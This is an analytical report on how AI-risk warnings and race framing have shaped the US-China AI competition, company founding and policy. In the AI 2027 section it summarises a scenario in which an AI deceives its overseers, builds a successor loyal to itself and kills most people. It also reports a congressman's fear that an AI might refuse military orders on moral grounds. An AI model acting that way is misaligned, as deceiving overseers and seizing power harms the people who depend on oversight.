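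ControlAI thinks Britain matters anyway because the group hopes to assemble a coalition of countries that would prohibit superintelligence and enforce the ban with inspections and sanctions, much as governments restrict nuclear weapons. In the two-company example, the coalition would change the payoffs from outside. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, including more than 100 in Canada and Germany. Its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff and like-minded researchers gave evidence. Lawmakers in several countries have given the group a hearing, but enforcement of a ban is still only a plan.

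### Meetings on Capitol Hill

Congressional staffers have raised competition with China without prompting. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. The staffers were friendly, curious and short of time. They asked how to regulate without stifling innovation and "without losing to China".

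Orpheus had expected congressional staffers to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few did. Many agreed that it was a serious concern and were glad that somebody else was working on it. About one office in ten was considering leading on legislation. Only about four staffers, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings, both cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help a bill along. This is far below the British rate, but the British figure counts people who signed a statement, which is easier than moving a bill through Congress.

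Many staffers asked to see draft legislation, and Orpheus regretted not bringing any. Like the British parliamentarian, the staffers wanted a specific restraint to consider.

ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and has helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. In its account of this work, the group doesn't report how many of those it briefed now support a prohibition. The number of people who sent messages is also smaller than the message total suggests. By early 2026 the group had counted over 160,000 messages in Britain and America from just over 30,000 people, or about five each. In the United States it tells lawmakers that no one should be allowed to build superintelligence, including "foreign adversaries like China". This at least addresses the objection, because it makes restraint conditional on China being bound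 too.

Volunteers from PauseAI, another campaign group, made a similar case to Congress in 2026, asking for a US-China treaty to halt frontier AI. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one participant's account, describes the meetings as hard to evaluate but apparently positive. Congressional staff are usually polite to visitors, as Orpheus also noted, so a pleasant meeting is weak evidence of support.

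Congressional staff also get briefings from people other than safety campaigners. In the summer of 2025, 24 of them attended a training course at Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power* (2025) reports that a panel of security and technology experts there told them America must sharpen its competitive edge against China. Nobody seems to have compared staff who heard this with staff who heard a warning about extinction, although the same offices may well have heard both messages.

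Members of Congress often combine the two messages. In June 2025, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a scene from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, and described the machines as a form of AGI that had escaped human control. He then treated this danger to every country as a reason to worry about China, saying that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and that "We cannot let this happen" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

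Beall (2025), a witness at a congressional hearing, was grateful for the headlines about America's AI race with China because they had at least partly woken people up. But he told the committee that there were two races, one of which was a contest for economic, military and political advantage that Americans already understood. He also warned about superintelligence, and some members took up the point. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could threaten them all.

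Tokuda's question is much closer to an argument for coordination than Krishnamoorthi's speech, since it gives America a reason to want Chinese AI to be safe as well as slow. But fear of AI doesn't always lead to arguments for coordination. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by the Office of Rep. Min, describes a House subcommittee roundtable held in April 2026. One member worried about federal workers giving government data to chatbots, and another about AI-generated pornography. John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force.

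## Early warnings about AI that brought in new competitors, 2014–2023

Most lawmakers first heard in the 2020s that AI might threaten humanity. Investors and entrepreneurs had heard it a decade earlier, and some of them responded by starting AI companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has warned since the early 2000s that superintelligence could kill everyone, so this was partly a joke at his expense, but Altman also gave reasons, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the British company DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings are a serious case of what Bostrom called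 an attention hazard.

### DeepMind's first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. The following year, Legg said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. The founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's research institute, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce them. Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, he liked the company partly because almost nobody else believed in it.

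Two later investors did worry about AI. Elon Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to "keep an eye on what's going on", as Shen (2017) reported. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI safety, also invested. The forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* presented the two men as equal backers, but Tallinn replied that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent.

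People who feared AI introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel and provided some of the company's funding. DeepMind might have found other backers, since its founders already intended to build AGI and both Google and Facebook wanted to buy it by 2014. But investors in AGI were scarce in 2010, and without Thiel the company might have started later or stayed smaller.

Musk tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and lost to Google. In *Superintelligence*, published that summer, Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than they are. He also warned that a race would tempt developers to neglect safety, and recommended collaboration. Musk told his Twitter followers to read the book. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended it in a February 2015 blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest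 threat to humanity's survival. Within months he and Musk were planning a competitor to DeepMind.

### "Someone other than Google"

Altman and Musk's emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and a forum user collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and treat safety as a primary requirement, and Musk agreed.

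Altman had also been planning a public letter calling for regulation. He suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. He does not seem to have published it. He may have sincerely believed that waiting would help the letter, since he had also promised to support all regulation "aggressively". But regulation might have restrained Google and every later entrant, while the laboratory could only compete with them.

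One of the routes of amplification described earlier is moving first because someone less responsible otherwise will, and sometimes this reasoning is sound. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if Google builds AGI unopposed and 10 per cent if a more careful newcomer builds it first, and the newcomer has an even chance of winning. Its entry then lowers the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, provided that competition doesn't make either side less careful. If competition adds more than five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the newcomer's entry raises the overall risk. In general, entry helps only if the newcomer's chance of winning, multiplied by its advantage in safety, is greater than the risk that competition adds. In the published emails from 2015, the founders wrote a good deal about Google and winning, but very little about how a second serious contender would affect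 the first.

On the day OpenAI launched, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and OpenAI raised its founding salaries by $100,000 the next day. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, an approach much like the one American planners had taken to Soviet missiles.

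News about China played a smaller part. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested that it might be "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed, and proposed that OpenAI add a for-profit business in 2018 and eventually become a government project. But Brockman's notes from eight days earlier show that he and Musk were already discussing whether a non-profit was still the right structure, and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had just told them that AGI would need far more hardware. So the Chinese plan supported a decision they were already close to making. These messages are genuine, but they are a partisan selection that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against Musk.

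In court in April 2026, Musk said that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety, and implied that Musk worried most when somebody else was in charge. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May, but that doesn't settle how sincere his fears were. The emails are better evidence because he wrote them years before the dispute, and they show that he feared DeepMind and also wanted to beat it.

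Altman's claim that Yudkowsky played a "critical" role in OpenAI's founding has less support. It rests mainly on Altman's word, because Yudkowsky's name doesn't appear in the collected emails from 2015. Yudkowsky may have influenced the founders indirectly, since Bostrom's book drew on his ideas.

Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers in a single team, and he felt betrayed. Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and used what they had heard to "double-cross" him. Altman had suggested a rival laboratory by May 2015, so the idea didn't come from that meeting unless the board met earlier.

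Distrust continued to lead people to found new AI companies. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that Musk's terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Musk left the board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. Each group thought the technology was too dangerous to leave to the people already building it. In the 2013 race model, adding teams narrows the leader's margin, so these decisions together could do harm even if every newcomer were more careful than the last.

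By 2022 OpenAI itself wanted to discourage new entrants. That October, Altman emailed its board that he would like to release a small language model before a competitor did, partly to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (trial evidence quoted in Willison 2026). The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Book review*, it rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. TIME later reported that Anthropic had in fact been holding back an early version of its chatbot Claude, partly for fear of setting off a race. This restraint couldn't reassure OpenAI, which didn't know about it. Announcing it might not have reassured OpenAI either, because the announcement would also have revealed that Anthropic had a competitive model.

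Bostrom and Yudkowsky publicised a danger, while OpenAI's founders discussed their rivals in private. OpenAI's history is therefore good evidence that news of danger can attract competitors, but it doesn't show what happens when people publicise competitive pressure.

### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

The first prominent public warning about an AI arms race concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The signatories argued that a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. Rappler's *Hawking, Musk seek ban on weaponized artificial intelligence* reported that Musk and Hassabis both signed.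 About a month earlier, Musk had privately agreed to help build a rival to Hassabis's company. It was easier for them to agree about weapons because neither company's plans depended on them.

By January 2016 the letter had 3,037 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 from other people, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Toby Walsh, one of the letter's organisers, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that it was meant to "help move the UN talks along". Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons informally since 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons. In December 2016 they set up a formal group of experts, which agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. But any member of the convention can block a treaty, because decisions require consensus, and in 2021 the members failed to agree even to negotiate one. In December 2023 the UN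 General Assembly voted by 152 to 4 to express concern and collect governments' views. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained.

Meanwhile, the major powers kept developing autonomous weapons. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces.

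There is little sign that the letter encouraged this build-up. In November 2014, eight months before the letter, the Pentagon had announced a strategy that relied heavily on autonomy, and its officials justified it by pointing to Chinese and Russian weapons. Like the nuclear freeze campaigners, the signatories proposed a restraint that applied to everyone. But they lacked the freeze campaign's votes, and they were appealing to a body where the countries most interested in the weapons had a veto.

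The letter may have had more influence on researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, in a blog post that cited a global competition for leadership in AI. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the post.

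### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. Its signatories described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main companies, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and two of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

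Companies in an assurance game need a joint, public and verifiable pause. But the letter's signatories didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause, and its terms favoured companies that were behind. Those companies could have kept training until they matched GPT-4, while OpenAI would have had to pause and lose its lead. Altman objected in April that the letter lacked technical detail. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This was the sort of assurance the signatories wanted from a leading company, but rivals couldn't check it and most of them were trying to catch up anyway.

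No major company announced a pause. Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, almost two weeks before the date on the letter calling for one, so the letter can't have given him the idea. His critics suspected that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up, and the letter's terms would have allowed him to do so. He may also have believed, as in 2015, that dangerous technology was safer under his control. When he announced the company in July, Fortune ran a headline referring to his earlier remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

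The letter probably did little to intensify competition, because ChatGPT had already intensified it. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, Microsoft agreed in January to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models or chatbots in the eight days before the letter. Investors would have known about the race without it. About five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and blamed OpenAI and Microsoft.

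The letter's effect on governments is easier to find. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law published a reply. They found some of the letter's claims alarmist but agreed with its core message, and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit. The British government published a light-touch plan for AI regulation a week after the letter's date, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. Between the two, Geoffrey Hinton had begun to warn publicly about AI, and the heads of the three leading companies had signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so the pause letter was one of several influences on Sunak.

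In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. None of these measures required anyone to slow down. A review of Mallaby's book in The Wire lists Bletchley among the failed experiments in governing AI. That is fair if the summit was meant to end the race. But the summit also led governments to set up institutes that test new models, and rivals who want to restrain each other will need independent testers.

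ChatGPT would have led to hearings even without the letter, since Congress regularly questions the makers of popular new technology. But those hearings might have concentrated on copyright, jobs and misinformation. The signatories and Hinton probably helped to put loss of control on the agenda. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told *The Guardian* that September that he hadn't expected companies to stop, and that executives had told him privately that they wanted to slow down but couldn't do it alone. If they meant it, several companies were in an assurance game, but none could be sure that the others were too, and private remarks to Tegmark didn't reassure their rivals.

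### The case against keeping quiet

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people worried about AI should say more about what it can do, though the history of DeepMind and OpenAI might suggest that they should say less. He had helped start a team, now the evaluator METR, that tests whether AI models can do dangerous things, and some people feared that publishing its results would attract investment. Christiano accepted that it might, but he thought that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments act mainly on evidence of what AI can do. He thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent, and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

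He had two main reasons for thinking the harm was small. The people pushing AI forward already knew what their models could do and were spending heavily, so published results would mostly inform outsiders. He also thought that faster progress now would mean slower progress later, because companies would already have made the easy improvements. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day in 2023 would slow it by half a day later. That breaks even if a day close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth two days now, because researchers and governments will be working much harder on the problem, and it is a clear gain if that day is worth four. But he considered any later slowdown from zero to 0.9 days plausible, and if it is only a tenth of a day, a later day has to be worth ten days now to break even.

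These guesses are hard to test. Investment in AI rose steeply in 2024 and 2025, so any slowdown resulting from the earlier speed-up had not yet happened. Christiano also acknowledged that he had a stake in the answer, but said he had supported the team because he already believed in sharing. His stronger point is that a warning's effect depends on its audience. Bostrom's readers in 2014 had no working system to look at, and few politicians act on a danger that remote. The people most willing to act were wealthy, confident technologists whose expertise was in building AI. In 2023 anyone could try ChatGPT, so a similar warning moved legislators as well. It also did less harm, because most of the likely competitors had already entered the field.

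In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, Katja Grace questioned whether an AI race should be taken for granted, as OpenAI's founders had done before they started the organisation. She observed that many people who thought AI might destroy humanity had barely considered trying to slow it down, and went straight to asking who should win. She argued that someone who sees that speed may not benefit the racer can try to persuade the others of this instead of overtaking them. She also listed technologies that people have held back from despite real incentives, including human cloning, some kinds of genetic engineering and geoengineering.

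Altman's email of May 2015 illustrates Grace's point. He asked whether anyone could stop AI, answered in a sentence, and moved on to who should build it. He didn't consider delaying it by a few years, which regulation might have done. Grace's examples are less persuasive as forecasts, because nobody expected human cloning to earn billions of dollars or win a war, while by 2023 many investors and generals expected AI to do both.

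## "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027": two warnings read in Washington

By 2024 some people warning about AI were writing for the American government as well as for researchers and investors. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that the United States had to win a race to superintelligence. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released *AI 2027*, a story in which such a race can end with nearly everyone dead. Both men had left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. They agreed about much of the technology, so officials' responses to the two texts give some idea of how much the framing of a warning matters.

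### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He lost his job after complaining about the company's security. He based his forecast on past trends. Companies were roughly tripling the computing power behind their best models every year, and better methods were worth about another tripling, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He thought this growth had taken models from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright secondary-school pupil in four years, and that a second jump of the same size would produce AGI by 2027. He expected copies of that system to then take over AI research. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected superintelligence only about a year after AGI.

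In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner extends his forecast from software to war. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed over 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He reasons that if superintelligent researchers could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years in AI would give as large an advantage as the coalition had, and might even let a country disarm a nuclear power. This depends heavily on how fast designs can be turned into weapons, since factories and field tests take time however clever the designer. He acknowledges such frictions but thinks a lead of only months could still be decisive.

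China appears in the essay mostly as a future rival. Aschenbrenner rated its best models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories, but wrote that "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, it could build more data centres than America and steal the algorithms to run on them. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. Chips make up 50 to 60 per cent of a data centre's cost, so on his figures an equally powerful Chinese one would cost 1.5 to 2.2 times as much, which a determined government could afford. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He admitted that he did not know what China's leaders intended.

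Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement, he argues, might gain a decisive advantage within months. In the two-player example, this means the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is so large that each side would race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

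He wants a long lead instead, because a country can use part of it for safety work. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to test its systems and still be eighteen months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted limits on superintelligence. This is a settlement on the winner's terms, and Chinese officials who read the essay would have a good reason to speed up before the offer came.

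In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the companies to work for the government much as Boeing does for the Pentagon. He said he was mainly making a forecast, and that the project would happen whether or not anyone liked it. But he also called the project the only sane option and thought an early start would be better, so an official could easily read the forecast as advice.

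Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the forecast too. Lawfare noted in August 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. A course page from Aalborg University later put the fund, also called Situational Awareness, at more than $1.5 billion. Such a fund gains when companies and governments spend more on AI, and a race makes them spend more, so he could profit if officials acted on what he wrote. This doesn't show that he was insincere, since people who believe a forecast often bet on it.

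### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its annual report to Congress. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), proposes multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends that the Pentagon give the project its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before any others.

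The evidence that Aschenbrenner inspired the commission's proposal is circumstantial. The timing fits, and Ivanka Trump had recommended his essay to her followers that September. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. The commission had also held a hearing on AI and other emerging technologies in February 2024, before the essay appeared. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project to his colleagues, described his reasons in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) without mentioning Aschenbrenner. He did say the work would consist of contracts with companies, which is close to the comparison with Boeing.

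The commissioners may have borrowed from Aschenbrenner, but their recommendation leaves out his proposals to protect AI laboratories from spies, build a lead long enough to allow time for safety work, and eventually offer rivals a deal. A commenter on the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* searched the report for "alignment", the usual word for making AI do what people intend, and did not find it used in that sense.

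The commission's own evidence did not show China racing for AGI. Its report, almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where it recommends building it. The report said the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. It cited industry insiders who thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, who put the gap at two years or more, although some analysts thought the best Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 by June 2024. It documented heavy state spending, including more than $150 billion on semiconductors since 2014. But it also described regulators who made companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that a chatbot's answers were "safe", an odd requirement for a country in a race.

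The chapter was also carelessly drafted. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. It defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task, so Congress could not have known when the programme had succeeded.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the defence software company Palantir, nevertheless told Anna Tong of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Kuiken was more careful, telling his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which seemed to prove him right. That May, The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as assuming that China's "best is behind the curtain". Some caution of this kind is sensible, because a secret lead could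 be dangerous. But no evidence can count against the assumption that a rival's best work is always hidden, and in 1960 the same assumption would have justified arming against any number of Soviet missiles.

When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken conceded there were risks, but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His preference for American control of the technology doesn't help if neither government can control it.

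### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the programme. The commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers in February 2025, but their priorities soon changed. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes that November's annual report, which called for a large quantum technology initiative. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice-chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. The 2026 annual report made 30 recommendations, focused on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). In its defence act of December 2025, Congress took the smaller step of requiring the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI and rivals' progress towards it.

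The closest thing to a government project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It aims to use AI for scientific research, and the order did not call for building AGI. By July 2026 the administration had announced more than $5 billion for it, with over 15 agencies taking part, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The American Institute of Physics reported that companies and other partners had promised over $800 million more, including $40 million in AI use and cloud credits from Google.

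Private companies supplied money on the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4 per cent of America's national income, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, had committed to spend about the same amount each year. Because investors were paying, Congress had little reason to fund a race as well.

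Some people in Washington also doubted the Manhattan Project analogy. In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball asked how useful such a project would have been for electricity or computers. The original made a handful of bombs for one customer, and he leaned against treating AGI as a similar project. Ball joined the White House as an AI adviser the following spring.

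### A story with two endings

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month account of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its models, and a state-backed Chinese competitor, DeepCent, stays close behind. By the autumn OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person. Its overseers then find signs that it has been deceiving them, though they can't prove it. If OpenBrain stops using Agent-4, it may lose its lead of about two months.

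The race causes the disaster by taking away the time needed to resolve this doubt. No one in the story wants a catastrophe, but each shortcut makes sense to someone whose rival is two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials votes on what to do, and the story splits in two there.

In the first ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The officials give that successor more and more power because it helps them compete with China. It negotiates a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to models whose written reasoning people can check. Most people survive, but a small group of Americans gains enormous power, and peace depends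 on a bargain with a Chinese AI that its makers don't control.

The second ending depends on government action as well as a wise vote. The American president makes rival companies hand over computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from about 20 to 50 per cent. OpenBrain can then be more careful and still stay ahead of DeepCent. This is a version of Aschenbrenner's long lead. The two texts disagree about whether America would use a lead wisely, but in both of them the lead gives time for the safety work. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, said when it published the endings that neither was a recommendation.

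The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay on American policy towards China, agrees with another critic that such scenarios assume leaders will be "extremely cavalier" about the balance of power. A government that thought its rival was months from a decisive advantage might attack data centres, or Taiwan's chip factories, well before any committee voted. On this view, *AI 2027* overestimates how long the race would stay peaceful.

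Vice President JD Vance was the most senior official to say that he had read *AI 2027*. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, so in May 2025, and added that he worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also thought that the Pope was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. Vance took the danger seriously, but reading the paper hadn't convinced him that a pause was possible.

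In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. AI safety researchers already knew the phrase "Plan A". In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had used it for a future in which governments have enough political will for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and leaves perhaps ten years for safety work. His Plan B needs only the American government to act, by helping its companies gain a lead of one to three years and use that time for safety work. Aschenbrenner's proposal and the second ending of *AI 2027* are both closer to Plan B. A reader like Vance, who doubted that China would stop, needed a version of Plan A that explained how China could be made to stop.

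### If the premise is true

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against an American race to superintelligence, starting from the main premise of those who favour one, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that the same power that makes winning look valuable also increases the risks of war, loss of control and a coup at home.

Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially, and that a narrow win would probably be a pyrrhic victory. But he thinks an agreement would collapse, so the best option is a dangerous race with a long lead. The disagreement is partly about verification. His objection to a treaty would be much weaker if inspections could work as they do in the two-player example. Otherwise, Katzke and Futerman would have shown that the race is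 terrible but not how to get out of it.

Futerman had already criticised Aschenbrenner in a 2024 forum post, *Against Aschenbrenner*. He drew on securitisation theory, which studies how speakers turn an issue into a matter of national survival and so justify measures that people would normally reject. He thought Aschenbrenner had done this with AI while giving too little thought to a pause. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that American companies describe AI as a contest for supremacy to reach officials in Washington, but officials in Beijing hear them too. If those officials believe that losing means permanent subjection, they have a reason to race, steal models or stop the other side by force.

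Some of the Chinese measures that Werner describes can't be a response to Aschenbrenner. China announced a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024, a month before his essay, and had already restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips. American export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, are a much more likely cause. A government probably learns more from a rival's actions against its industry than from an essay.

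### Is China racing to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, examines how the idea of a race between America and China for AGI, and for the decisive advantage it would bring, took hold in the United States. He found little evidence that China's leaders had adopted that goal, though he doesn't deny that the two countries compete over AI. He calls the story of a race dangerous because it could prompt China to start racing.

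Chinese ambitions are real. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that in Chinese can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by over $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute used Wu's announcement to argue that a moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. Wu spoke about four weeks before the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence, not shortly after it as Roussel and colleagues say, so he was not exploiting an American call for restraint.

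Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. This slightly weakens the case made by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who had found no such barriers, although the authorities may simply have feared arrests or the loss of trade secrets.

Other evidence points to different priorities. China's main AI policy of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030. Around the same time, regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which the United States had just allowed back into China. That makes more sense for a government planning a domestic chip industry for the 2030s than for one that expects AGI to be decisive within two years and so would want every good chip it could get.

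Even hawkish American bodies now make serious complaints about Chinese AI that concern markets, espionage and influence rather than a dash for AGI. The USCC's August 2026 report on data argued that China was collecting information from its factories, vehicles and companies to train AI for business, driverless cars and robots. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed close to the best American models and had spread through the American economy. It accused China of using them to make other countries dependent on its technology, and found that much of China's apparent progress came from copying the abilities of American models. Some of the evidence is in a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check.

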